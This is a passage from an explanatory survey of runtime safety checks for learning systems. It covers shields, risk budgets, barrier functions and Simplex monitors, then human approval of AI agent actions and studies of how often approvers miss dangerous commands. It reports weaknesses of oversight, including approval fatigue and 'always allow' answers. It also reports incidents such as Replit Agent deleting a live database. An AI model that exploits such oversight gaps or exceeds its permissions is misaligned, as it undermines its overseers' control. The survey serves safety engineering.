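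Basin and colleagues also showed that a program can determine in advance whether a rule is enforceable if a finite automaton can express that rule, although the worst case takes a lot of computation. They proved that no general method exists for rules written in context-free grammars, which can express more rules than finite automata can.

A shield can do better with the delivery rule because it can issue actions as well as refuse them. If delivering is one of the drone's own actions, the shield can order it while there is still time. If delivery also requires the customer to open a hatch, the environment player in the shield's game can keep the hatch shut, so the starting state lies outside the winning region. Solving the game therefore shows whether the rule is enforceable in each case, to the extent that the model is right about who controls what.

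### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues gave the check more power over the program's output. Their "edit automaton" can suppress an action, let the program continue as if the action had happened, and carry it out later. It can therefore hold back a sequence of actions until the whole sequence satisfies the rule, then release it. Databases handle transactions similarly, so a payment takes effect completely or not at all.

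This method can enforce every reasonable rule that has what Ligatti and colleagues call the infinite renewal property. A rule has this property if an endless run satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of the run's initial segments do. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record". The automaton enforces that rule by holding back all the program's actions until the program writes the record.

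Other liveness properties don't qualify. One example is the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could follow this rule while always opening the next file before closing the previous one. After the first step, some file would always be open, so a check that waits for a moment with no open files would never finish.

Most physical systems can't use the method. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a check can't hold back an email until it has seen the reply. Similarly, a drone's shield can't wait to see the result of flying through a gap before deciding whether to allow it. The shield has to decide before the drone moves, so it needs the model to work out what could follow.

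### Shields for liveness

The simplest way a shield can support liveness is to keep the goal reachable. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must not drain its battery before reaching its destination. The shield blocks any move that would leave the drone unable to arrive. This ensures arrival only if the policy eventually tries every action the shield allows, as a learning agent does when it keeps choosing some actions at random. A trained policy that prefers to circle can do so until the drone has only just enough charge left to arrive.

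Without an assumption of this kind, the shield has to force progress at some point. It is hard to say when, because the policy might have reached the goal by itself if the shield steps in early, but may never reach it if the shield always waits.

*Follow the STARs* handles this for all ω-regular specifications, those that an automaton reading infinite runs can recognise. These include every LTL formula, such as G F charger, which requires a robot to visit its charger infinitely often. The method solves a game on the robot's transition graph and produces a strategy template, a set of local rules that describes infinitely many winning strategies. The rules forbid some moves and allow others only finitely often. They also require a robot that returns to a junction infinitely often to take one of the turns towards its goal infinitely often.

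Learned policies often assign a probability to each action. The shield shifts some of this probability towards the required turns, by an amount set by an enforcement parameter γ. Suppose a policy would never turn towards the charger, and the shield raises the probability of turning to 5% per visit to the junction. The chance that the robot passes the junction 100 times without turning is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. This chance approaches zero as the number of visits grows, so a robot that keeps returning will eventually turn with probability 1, but there is no upper bound on how long that takes. An operator can raise γ when the battery is low.

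With a small enough γ, the expected reward comes as close as the designer likes to that of the best unshielded policy, provided the robot can get from any state in the winning region to any other. A one-way door would break this condition. A smaller γ also makes visits to the charger rarer, so a higher reward comes with longer waits between visits. The shield requires information about which transitions are possible, but not about their probabilities. In the demonstration, a robot in a simple grid world had to visit certain cells while it collected rewards, and users could add walls and new goals as it moved.

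### Why a limit on each action does not limit the run

An absolute shield blocks every action that could lead to a violation. When no action is free of risk, it blocks them all, so engineers use a probabilistic shield instead. A probabilistic shield, such as those TempestPy computes, allows an action if the lowest achievable probability of a violation within h steps is at most a threshold ε. This calculation assumes that the system will act as safely as possible from the next step on. The horizon h usually has to be finite, because even a very rare accident eventually happens if the system runs forever. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests using the mission time or the expected battery life for h.

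In that article's demonstration, a drone flew through a town where the wind pushed it off course with 5% probability. With h = 20 and ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it took the shorter route between two buildings and kept a little more distance from the walls than an unshielded drone.

The threshold applies to each decision, though, and the risks of successive decisions add up. Another example in the article shows how far. Suppose that the chance of a violation within four steps must not exceed 0.1, and that the system can choose between action A, which is safe, and action B, which causes a violation with probability 0.1. The shield allows B at the start, because the system could choose A from then on and the total risk would be 0.1. At the next step the calculation starts afresh, and the shield allows B again for the same reason. A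 policy that chooses B four times has obeyed the shield throughout, but its chance of a violation is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34.

Even a small per-step risk threshold can allow a high chance of violation over a long mission. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one violation in 100 steps is 63%.

Forbidding B would work here because A is available. In other models every action carries some risk, so forbidding risky actions would leave the system with none. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also discusses permissive policies, which allow B only if the system hasn't used it before. These satisfy the specification, but they are hard to compute and tend to be overly cautious. The article's objection is that they restrict the system because of risks it took earlier, even when nothing went wrong.

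Whether this objection is fair depends on what the limit is for. A pilot whose drone has just come through a gust unharmed cares only about the risk ahead, so a threshold on each action is suitable. A regulator who allows one crash in a thousand flights has to count every gust, because other drones that took the same risk did crash, and so needs a limit on the risk over the whole run.

### Giving the whole run a risk budget

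One way to limit the risk over a whole run is to divide the permitted risk among the steps beforehand. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses thresholds ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … that add up to at most the total ε. For a run of T steps, each threshold can be ε/T. For an endless run, the thresholds can shrink fast enough that their sum stays within ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, they can be 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on. At each step, the shield calculates the risk of taking the proposed action and then following a backup policy trained to be as safe as possible. If this risk is below the step's threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

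In the example with actions A and B, equal shares would be 0.025 per step. The shield would then never allow B, although using B once would be within the limit. If the thresholds shrink over time instead, a system that runs for a long time is eventually allowed almost no risk.

A shield's guarantee depends on how much is known about the environment. If the transition probabilities are known, Goodall and Belardinelli prove safety from the start of training, provided that the backup policy stays within the total limit from every starting state. If the program estimates the probabilities from data, the guarantee is statistical. If it learns only an estimate of the risk, the proof shows only that the estimate eventually becomes correct, so it doesn't guarantee safety before then.

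Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, waste less of the budget. Each state carries a number q, the risk that the system may still take from there on. When the policy chooses an action a, it also assigns a budget α(s′) to every state s′ that could come next. The shield requires that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) · α(s′) ≤ q,

so the average of the next budgets can't exceed the present one. No state may receive less than the lowest risk achievable from it, and a state in which a violation has occurred counts as 1.

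In the example, the system starts with a budget of q = 0.1. Choosing B leads to a violation with probability 0.1 and lets the system continue with probability 0.9, so the budget x for continuing must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · x ≤ 0.1. Therefore x = 0, and the system can only choose A after that. With a starting budget of 0.2, x ≈ 0.11, which is enough for B once more but not a third time. Using B twice carries a risk of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, just below the limit of 0.2.

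Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that follows these rules stays within the limit over an endless run, so the shield needs no horizon. They also note that an earlier shield with a threshold on each action can violate the limit in practice. Their method requires the exact probabilities of all transitions that matter for safety and an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. Value iteration, the standard algorithm for computing this risk, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an underestimate. They therefore use variants that give a certified upper bound.

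*ProSh* (2025) applies risk budgets when no model is known, but the budgets are then only approximately consistent from one step to the next, so the guarantee is also approximate. Other work extends the specifications to safety requirements that contain one probability inside another, such as "with probability at least 0.9, the drone avoids every state from which the chance of a crash exceeds 0.01". *SC²* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield for a class of these nested requirements. It proves that the agent meets them at all times, including during training, and that the shield still allows the best safe policy.

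### When the probabilities are uncertain

Engineers rarely know the exact probability that the wind will push a drone sideways, but they can estimate it by flying the same move many times and counting how often it happens. If it never happens in 100 flights, the estimate is 0 and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to about 3.6%. A shield computed from the estimate alone would treat the move as perfectly safe.

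Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such intervals. They treat the environment as an opponent that may pick any probabilities within the intervals, and the shield keeps to a violation budget even under the worst choice. They prove that every policy the shield allows is safe for all probabilities in the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the policy is safe in the real environment too.

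All the intervals have to be right at once, so each must be wider. If a model has 1,000 uncertain transitions and the designer wants 95% confidence that every interval is right, each can have only a 0.005% chance of being wrong. The upper limit on the probability of a gust that never occurred in 100 flights then rises from 3.6% to about 10%. A shield based on so few flights may block nearly everything, or there may be no shield that meets the specification.

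The experiments used simulated environments, including a version of Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With few samples, it was sometimes impossible to construct a robust shield. When a robust shield could be constructed, it kept the agent within the safety limit but reduced its reward, and this loss shrank as the data increased. Agents with shields based on simple estimates often earned more reward, but they frequently broke the limit when samples were small or moderate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues measured safety on 15 test episodes for each of three training runs, which is too few to detect a rare failure, so the case for the robust shield rests mainly on the proof.

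Samples also can't prove that something never happens. The designer must therefore know which transitions are possible, or at least a minimum probability for any transition that exists. If every possible transition has a probability of at least 1%, enough flights without a gust make it very unlikely that gusts are possible. A gust that occurs once in 10,000 flights would violate this assumption, and data from flights without a gust would not reveal the violation.

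The result contains two probabilities that are easy to confuse. A designer might allow a violation in 1% of runs and ask for 95% confidence. If the intervals are right, each flight has at most a 1% risk of a violation. The 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the data were misleading, in which case the 1% limit may not hold for any flight. The proof also assumes that later wind behaves like the wind during the sampling flights. Data from a calm June would give narrow intervals around the wrong values for November.

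### When the shield cannot see the whole state

The calculations so far assume that the shield receives the exact current state. When satellite reception is poor, a drone may be able to narrow its position only to several cells. A conservative shield tracks every state that fits the observations received and allows an action only if it is safe in every one of them.

When a shield can't determine the exact state, there may be no action it can guarantee is safe, even if every possible state has a safe action. Suppose a drone in fog is directly east or west of a mast, in a street with buildings to the north and south, and the wind prevents it from hovering. It should fly away from the mast, but the shield can't determine which direction that is, so it can't guarantee that flying east or flying west is safe. A shield that looks ahead would have kept the drone out of the street or made it take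 a bearing before entering.

The number of possible sets of states doubles with every state in the model, so a model with 30 states has about a billion. Adding probabilities makes the problem harder, and some questions about the best policy are then undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer them in every case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, are still feasible for examples of some complexity. Such a shield is as safe as a complete one but wrongly blocks more actions.

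The guarantee now also depends on the sensor model, which must include every observation that each state could produce, including erroneous ones. If a faulty receiver reports a position 50 metres from the drone's true position and the model allows for errors of only 10 metres, the shield's set of possible states no longer contains the true state, and the shield checks actions against the wrong positions.

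### Continuous movement

Real vehicles move continuously, so a shield computed on a grid depends heavily on how well the grid fits their movement. According to *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024), a poorly aligned grid gives the game many transitions that the real system doesn't have, which makes the shield too cautious. In extreme cases, no grid in the original coordinates yields a shield, but a simple grid does after a change of coordinates. A circular path, for example, cuts across the cells of a square grid but stays in one row of a grid in polar coordinates.

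Reachability analysis works without a fixed grid. Before each action, the program computes a region containing every state the system could reach, given the limits on disturbances. The action is safe if this region touches no obstacle and the system can still carry out its fallback afterwards.

Suppose a car driving towards a wall at 20 m/s can brake at 5 m/s², and its policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. The car would cover 2 metres and reach 20.2 m/s, from which it needs 20.2² / (2 · 5) ≈ 40.8 metres to stop. The shield should therefore allow the acceleration only if the wall is more than 42.8 metres away. On a wet road where the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the distance would be 53 metres, so a shield that assumes dry-road braking would intervene 10 metres too late.

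Engineers can also prove such a condition once, for all speeds and distances. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) uses a logic for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. An engineer might describe a train that may accelerate only under certain conditions and may always brake, then use a theorem prover to prove that it never passes its stopping point. A simple rewrite of the controller's description then produces the program that checks each action. This method covers infinitely many states without a grid, but someone has to find the proof.

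### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function expresses the safe region as a single number h(x), which is zero or more in every safe state x. Suppose the system moves according to ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state and u is the control input. The shield requires

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which h changes. The function α increases with h, and α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor and the enforcement parameter.) At the edge of the safe region, h is zero and can't decrease further, so the system can't cross. Inside the region, h may fall, but the maximum rate at which it can fall shrinks as h approaches zero.

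For a drone approaching a wall at speed v from a distance h, the condition becomes v ≤ γh. With γ = 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away and up to 0.5 m/s at 1 metre. It slows down smoothly and never touches the wall.

If the policy proposes an input u that breaks the condition, the shield looks for the smallest change to u that restores it. Because the condition is linear in u, the search is a quadratic program, an optimization problem that computers can solve many times a second, and it needs no table of states.

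Finding h is difficult because the condition guarantees safety only if some possible input satisfies it everywhere in the safe region. For a drone that can change speed instantly, the distance to the wall works as h. A car needs time to brake, so its function has to subtract the braking distance, giving h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v is the speed and b is the braking deceleration. In effect, the designer has to find a formula for the winning region or part of it. The guarantee no longer applies if a gust is stronger, or the brakes are weaker, than the model allows.

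### Signal temporal logic

Time in LTL is measured in steps, but many requirements for robots involve clock time and measured quantities. Signal temporal logic adds time intervals to the operators. F[0,90] p means that p becomes true within 90 time units, and G[0,210] p means that p stays true for 210 time units. Here p can be a statement about numbers, such as "the battery is above 20%". Because every interval ends, a finite run is always enough to determine whether the system has met the specification.

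Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, use barrier functions to enforce such specifications during training. In their simulations, a robot learns to monitor an area but must also visit a charging station that moves around. The robot doesn't know where the station will go next, only how fast it can move. The barrier function is the time to spare:

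b = time left − worst-case distance / (top speed of the robot − strongest disturbance).

Suppose the robot has 60 time steps left and the station is 20 metres away. The station can move 0.2 metres per step, so in the worst case the robot must cover 20 + 60 · 0.2 = 32 metres. If the robot moves 1 metre per step and disturbances can reduce that by 0.2, it needs 40 steps and has 20 to spare. While there is time to spare, the shield leaves the policy largely unrestricted. As the margin b approaches zero, the shield pushes the robot towards the station. When there are several tasks, a planner puts them in a feasible order, and the most urgent task determines b.

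The robot had to visit one of two moving chargers within every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of cases during training. A harder specification required it to reach two randomly moving targets in set time windows, stay at each for 10 steps, and visit a charger every 110 steps. It met this specification 95.2% of the time. Every episode began in a state from which the planner had found a feasible order, so these failures count against the method.

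Yüksel and colleagues attribute them mainly to late arrivals. Their optimization problem includes a slack variable ε, which relaxes the barrier condition when the robot can't move fast enough to satisfy it. They prove that the robot is then at most ε/γ steps late. But the program sets ε during the run, so an engineer can't use this formula to work out in advance how late the robot may be. A short delay may be harmless for a charging visit, but it could cause a collision if the same method had to keep two vehicles apart at a crossing. The simulated robot could also change its velocity instantly, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full treatment of more realistic movement to later work.

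### The Simplex design

Control engineers had a simpler arrangement, the Simplex design, in the 1990s, well before anyone applied shields to learning. It combines an unverified advanced controller, a simple backup controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers have used it in aircraft, and Goodall and Belardinelli count it among the ideas behind shielding.

The monitor uses the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. At each control step, it predicts which states the system could reach by the next step under the advanced controller. If any of them is outside the set, the monitor hands control to the backup immediately, while the backup can still keep the system safe. Otherwise, the advanced controller stays in charge. Some versions return control to the advanced controller once the system is inside the set by a margin large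 enough to prevent rapid switching between the two.

Analysing one known backup, as engineers do for a Simplex monitor, takes much less computation than solving a game over every possible response. It also makes the monitor more cautious, because any particular backup is safe from only some of the states in the winning region. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind a stopped lorry, and needs 40 metres to brake. A backup that can only brake can't prevent a collision, but if the next lane is free, the car can still swerve, so it is inside the winning region. A Simplex monitor with a braking backup would have taken over at 40 metres, while a shield that includes steering could have waited. A better backup reduces the difference but is harder to verify.

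Engineers can replace or retrain the advanced controller without repeating the proof. They must verify the backup in every state where the monitor might activate it, and the switch must be fast enough. Goodall and Belardinelli keep the same structure but learn the backup too, so engineers don't have to design it by hand, but the backup's reliability then depends on the model or the data.

### Guarantees and their conditions

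All the guarantees below also require that the policy can't bypass the check.

| Type of shield | Guarantee | Assumption | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | No run violates the safety property | The model includes everything that can happen, and the system starts in the winning region | An event outside the model |
| Liveness, by strategy templates | The required events happen with probability 1, with no deadline | The transition graph is right | A route that is closed in reality but open in the graph |
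| Probabilistic, with a threshold on each action | After each allowed action, the system can keep the risk over h steps to at most ε | The probabilities are right | A wrong probability; the guarantee never limited the whole run |
| Probabilistic, with a risk budget | The whole run violates the property with probability at most p | The safety-relevant probabilities are right | A wrong probability |
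| Robust | The same limit p, with a chosen confidence | The samples are representative, and the possible transitions or their minimum probability are known | A change in the environment after sampling |
| Partial observation, absolute | No violation from any state that fits the observations | The model includes all sensor errors | A reading that the model excludes |
| Control barrier function | The system stays in the safe region | The equations of motion and limits on disturbances are right, and a suitable input always exists | A stronger disturbance or weaker brakes |
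| Signal temporal logic with slack | The system completes its tasks on time or with a delay that depends on the slack | The robot can change velocity at once, and the targets' top speeds are known | A faster target |
| Simplex | The system stays where the backup can keep it safe | Engineers have verified the backup, and the monitor has the true state | A fault in the backup, or a late switch |

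## How human approval works and how much human time it takes

A human approver needs less preparation than a shield but has to judge actions while the system runs. Whether this is practical depends on how many decisions the approver has to make and how long each one takes.

### What the approver sees

In the Atari experiments of Saunders and colleagues, the overseer watched the game screen and knew which action the agent was about to take. The screen showed nearly everything that mattered, which is rare outside games.

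*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 software agents in everyday use, 15 of which ask for approval while they work. Some requests give no context for deciding whether to allow the action, so the user has to guess. More often, the user sees the raw command on a single line. Some displays are better, such as a comparison of a file before and after a change, but most requests are for single commands, which come with the least information.

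A raw command may not tell the user enough to judge it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains, and the user doesn't see that code. For the delivery drone, the equivalent would be a message reading "Move north?" with no map. Of the 290 reports in that study, 105 involved a problem with user review. In 80 the actions went through on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information to judge it.

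An approver can also judge a whole plan at once. Devin, a programming agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished code. This takes two decisions instead of dozens, but the user has to approve the plan before anyone knows what the agent will run into.

### What the approver can answer

In the simplest case, a person either allows or refuses an action. Many agents add a third answer, "always allow", which also approves later requests of the same kind. Wang, Li and Tian point out that each such answer permanently enlarges the set of actions that nobody reviews. LangChain, a software library for building agents, also lets the person edit an action before approving it.

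After a refusal, the agent still has to do something, and Saunders and colleagues handled this differently in each of their three games. In Pong, the replacement action was always "up", which moves the paddle away from the forbidden area at the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent's action went ahead without the shot, so "move left and fire" became "move left". In Road Runner, the agent received a penalty and had to choose again until it proposed an acceptable action. The program never blocked the action it rated least likely to be catastrophic, so the agent always had a move.

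The first two solutions work because one replacement action is safe in every situation. A drone between two buildings has no direction that is always safe, so its operator would have to find a safe move each time or rely on a fallback action.

### When no answer comes

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends sorting a software agent's actions into three levels. If an action is routine and the user can undo it, the agent goes ahead and only logs it. The agent also goes ahead with medium-risk actions, but sends the user a notification to read later. Before an expensive or irreversible action, it waits for the user to approve, reject or change the action.

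*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design that lets an agent work on other tasks while it waits for approval. The system saves the proposed action with all its details and gives the agent an estimated waiting time. If the approver agrees, the system carries out exactly the saved action. If not, the agent receives the approver's reason.

Saving an action until a person approves it suits an office program better than a drone. The wind may change within a minute of the request, so the operator may be approving an action based on outdated conditions. A physical system would have to check the saved action again before carrying it out.

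Saunders and colleagues suggest something similar for agents that are still learning. The program blocks any action that might lead to an unfamiliar state, and a person decides later whether it was safe. No one has to watch the agent constantly, but safe actions of this kind are wrongly blocked until the person reviews them. The program must also recognise every new kind of danger as unfamiliar, which is difficult.

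### Storing the person's decisions

Abel and colleagues proposed a way to reuse each human decision. In their example, an agent moves through a grid with a goal worth 1 point and lava pits that carry a 200-point penalty. The agent is in cell 33 and tries to move right, into the lava. The person blocks the move, and the program reports to the agent that it is still in cell 33 and has lost at least 200 points. The program also stores the pair (33, right) in a table, so if the agent tries the same move again, the program blocks it without asking anyone.

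The person can "retire" once the table contains every catastrophic pair. At best, this takes one human decision per catastrophic action, but the person has to keep watching until the agent has tried each of them. The person can't tell from the table alone whether it is complete.

Abel and colleagues also work out which actions a person can safely block with only a rough idea of how good each action is. Suppose the person's estimate of each action's expected return, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, is never off by more than β. The person can then safely block any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state.

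With β = 5 and a highest estimate of 100, the person blocks every action estimated below 90. This never blocks the best action, because the top-rated action is really worth at least 95, so the best one is too, and its estimate can't be below 90. An allowed action might really be worth as little as 85 while the best is worth as much as 105, so an allowed action is at most 20, or 4β, worse than the best one.

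Abel and colleagues state this limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only one choice at a time. An agent that made the worst permitted choice at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, that is a hundred times the stated limit.

Programs, not people, blocked the actions in these experiments. In Catcher, a simple game similar to Pong, a program blocked every action that would have pushed the paddle over a speed limit. An unprotected agent received a large penalty for those actions instead. After 400,000 actions it played almost as well as the protected agent, but its total return was about five times worse because of its early mistakes. In a second test, a program stopped a simulated taxi from dropping passengers anywhere except at their destination, and the agents learned faster. Correct blocks helped in both tests, but the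 tests did not measure whether people would block the right actions or how long they would take.

A table also works only if the same states come up again. A camera rarely produces the same image twice, so Abel and colleagues suggest replacing the table with a classifier. This program learns from the person's decisions to recognise catastrophic actions it has not seen before. The person trains it on some of the decisions, tests it on the rest, and stops reviewing actions if it passes.

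### Three Atari games

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues tried this with real human decisions, made by two of the researchers. For about four and a half hours, the two watched a new agent play a slowed-down game and blocked its catastrophic actions. The researchers then trained a neural network classifier on these decisions, and it took over the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

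Nobody minds if an agent loses at Atari, so the researchers had to decide what would count as a catastrophe:

| Game | Catastrophe | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | 0.0001 deaths per frame, against 0.005 without oversight |

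Without oversight, the agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. The blocking did not noticeably slow learning, and the protected agents scored better than agents that only received penalties.

The Pong classifier also worked on agents it had not been trained with. One had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden area, and the classifier still stopped every attempt it made to do so. Four hours of one person's work could therefore protect several policies, at least where the danger is this easy to recognise.

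Road Runner was harder. Late in training, the agent found situations that an early version of the classifier did not recognise as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level seen without oversight. The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames of training data and found mistakes in the labels. They spent 20 minutes correcting them and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This shows that a classifier learns the labeller's errors along with their judgement, and repeats those errors for as long as it runs.

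### Why the Pong agent kept trying

In Pong, the classifier remained necessary even after the agent had mastered the game, because the agent still tried to enter the forbidden area about once in 80 episodes despite the penalty.

To find the cause, Saunders and colleagues first removed the randomness from the agent's choices, so that it always took its top-rated action. The attempts became more frequent, at about one in 13 episodes. The researchers then stopped the agent from learning further. It now made an attempt about once in 330 episodes with random choices, and none without them.

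Continued learning was therefore the main cause. A neural network that trains on new data can lose what it learned from old data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An agent that avoids the forbidden area gets no new examples of the penalty for entering it, so later updates can erase what it learned about that penalty. In the trained agent, the probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

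The agents that only received penalties had the same problem. They caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate did not seem to be falling to zero in any of the games. A policy that keeps learning therefore needs a check for as long as it runs, even if it has behaved well for weeks.

### The cost in hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time C needed to train such a classifier as

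C = t × ρ × N.

Here t is the time per judgement, ρ is the number of observations the person has to look at for each catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong, a judgement took 0.8 seconds, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 examples were enough:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 s ≈ 4.4 hours.

The cost was this low because the untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden area. Once it had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have taken

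0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s ≈ 110 days.

Teaching a program to avoid the bottom of the screen this way would take 110 days of round-the-clock work, or about 330 eight-hour shifts. The method would be impractical even with faster judgements. At a tenth of a second each, which Saunders and colleagues give as the human minimum, the work would still take two weeks.

A careful policy therefore takes more human time to supervise this way than a clumsy one. This is awkward because engineers normally train a robot in simulation until it is fairly safe before letting it near people.

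Human approval also takes more time if the dangerous situations are hard to reach. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent of that period might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimated that this would take a year or more of human time, and at 0.8 seconds per frame it would take about two and a half years. Agents now learn faster and need fewer frames, but as the Pong calculation shows, an agent that quickly learns to avoid a danger also provides fewer examples of it.

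Deliberately starting the agent near danger can reduce the time an overseer needs to collect examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer blocked it a few times, it stayed to the left of the first barrier, where it couldn't get a penalty, so the overseer saw no shots at the other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right. Setting up near-crashes with a real drone is itself dangerous, so those examples would have to come mostly from simulation.

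### Slow worlds and last-moment rescues

Two conditions made the experiments possible. The first was that programmers could slow the game down to give the person time to respond. This may make training take too long, and it isn't possible with physical processes such as wind.

The second was that the overseer could still avert every catastrophe at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose the catastrophes with this in mind. In Pong, the paddle can move up just before it enters the forbidden area, so the overseer only has to notice where the paddle is and doesn't need to play well. But the decisive mistake behind a lost point may come hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, the overseer would have to understand the game well enough to recognise such a mistake when the agent makes it.

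Abel and colleagues make the same distinction for cars. Suppose that a car can brake at 5 m/s² and that its overseer needs 0.8 seconds per judgement, as in Pong. At 2 m/s, the car travels 1.6 metres while the overseer decides and another 0.4 metres while it brakes, so the overseer can start deciding 2 metres from the obstacle. At 20 m/s, the car travels 16 metres during the decision and 40 metres while braking, so the overseer has to start deciding at least 56 metres away, when nothing looks wrong yet.

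### Asking people less often

If each judgement takes a fixed time, asking for fewer of them saves human time. Claude Code reduces the number of requests with a sandbox, a set of folders and internet addresses that the agent may use freely. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the operating system enforces these limits, and the user has to decide only when the agent tries to go beyond them. Wang, Li and Tian cite Anthropic's figure that this reduced requests by 84%.

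A sandbox can safely save human time only if it restricts the agent enough. Wang, Li and Tian also describe an incident in July 2025 in which Replit Agent, another programming agent, deleted a live database during a development task. The sandbox was too permissive and gave the agent write access to the database.

Several research groups design the machine to request human help when needed. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained a simulated car with several methods, each allowed 2,000 steps of an expert's attention. With their method, the car later completed 82% of its test drives, compared with 58% for an earlier method that also requested help and 62% for the best method with constant supervision. In a small grid world, their method produced a better policy than the earlier one with about 400 expert steps instead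 of 2,000. However, the expert was a trained neural network, so the results don't reflect human fatigue or inattention.

In *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan used students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator. With the paper's method, the students were involved in 7,900 of 20,000 training steps, compared with all 20,000 for two methods that required constant supervision. The method also led to fewer safety violations during training, 51 compared with 63 and 64. On a five-point scale, the students rated the concentration it required at 1.6, compared with 4.5 and 4.7 for constant supervision. The policy it produced still failed 60% of its test drives, while the policies trained under constant supervision failed more than 80%.

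One study with a real robot found a smaller saving. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), 20 people supervised a four-legged Spot robot as it explored an outdoor area. They also had to check objects the robot had detected, so they couldn't watch it constantly. With fixed rules, such as an alert whenever the robot hardly moved for 12 seconds, they received 17 alerts per ten-minute session. A learned rule reduced this to 10.7, and the robot explored 14% more ground. Participants also reported a lower workload, but about a third of the alerts still didn't lead to a useful intervention. The alerts requested help rather than permission, so a late answer wasted time but didn't let a dangerous action through.

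The largest reduction in human time comes from *UniIntervene++*, which trained a real robot arm on five tasks such as plugging in a USB connector and folding a towel. A person controlled the arm for 0.77% of the training steps, compared with 54% under an earlier method that relied on an operator for corrections. The trained robot also succeeded more often, in 90% of trials compared with 84%.

During training, something other than the robot's own policy still controlled the arm for 56% of the steps, but nearly all of this help came from two automatic controllers. One steered the arm back towards a demonstrated path, and the other followed a structured plan for the task. When the researchers removed the second controller on two tasks, the robot never succeeded at either. Part of the operator's work had therefore shifted to preparing for training.

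*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) warns that people may take over less often yet spend more total time on oversight, because somebody has to provide demonstrations, label outcomes and maintain the automatic checks. The 0.77% counts only the steps in which a person moved the arm. It excludes any time spent watching the robot, which a person could override at any point.

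## How often human approvers catch dangerous actions

Researchers have to measure how often human approvers miss dangerous actions because they can't calculate it. In ordinary use, dangerous requests are rare and a missed one may go unnoticed, so the clearest figures come from experiments in which researchers hide dangerous requests among ordinary ones and count how many people refuse them.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

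Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, through a research vendor, paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

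The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

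Anthropic tested the same commands on the classifier in Claude Code's "auto mode", which allows or blocks actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its block rate did not fall in longer sessions.

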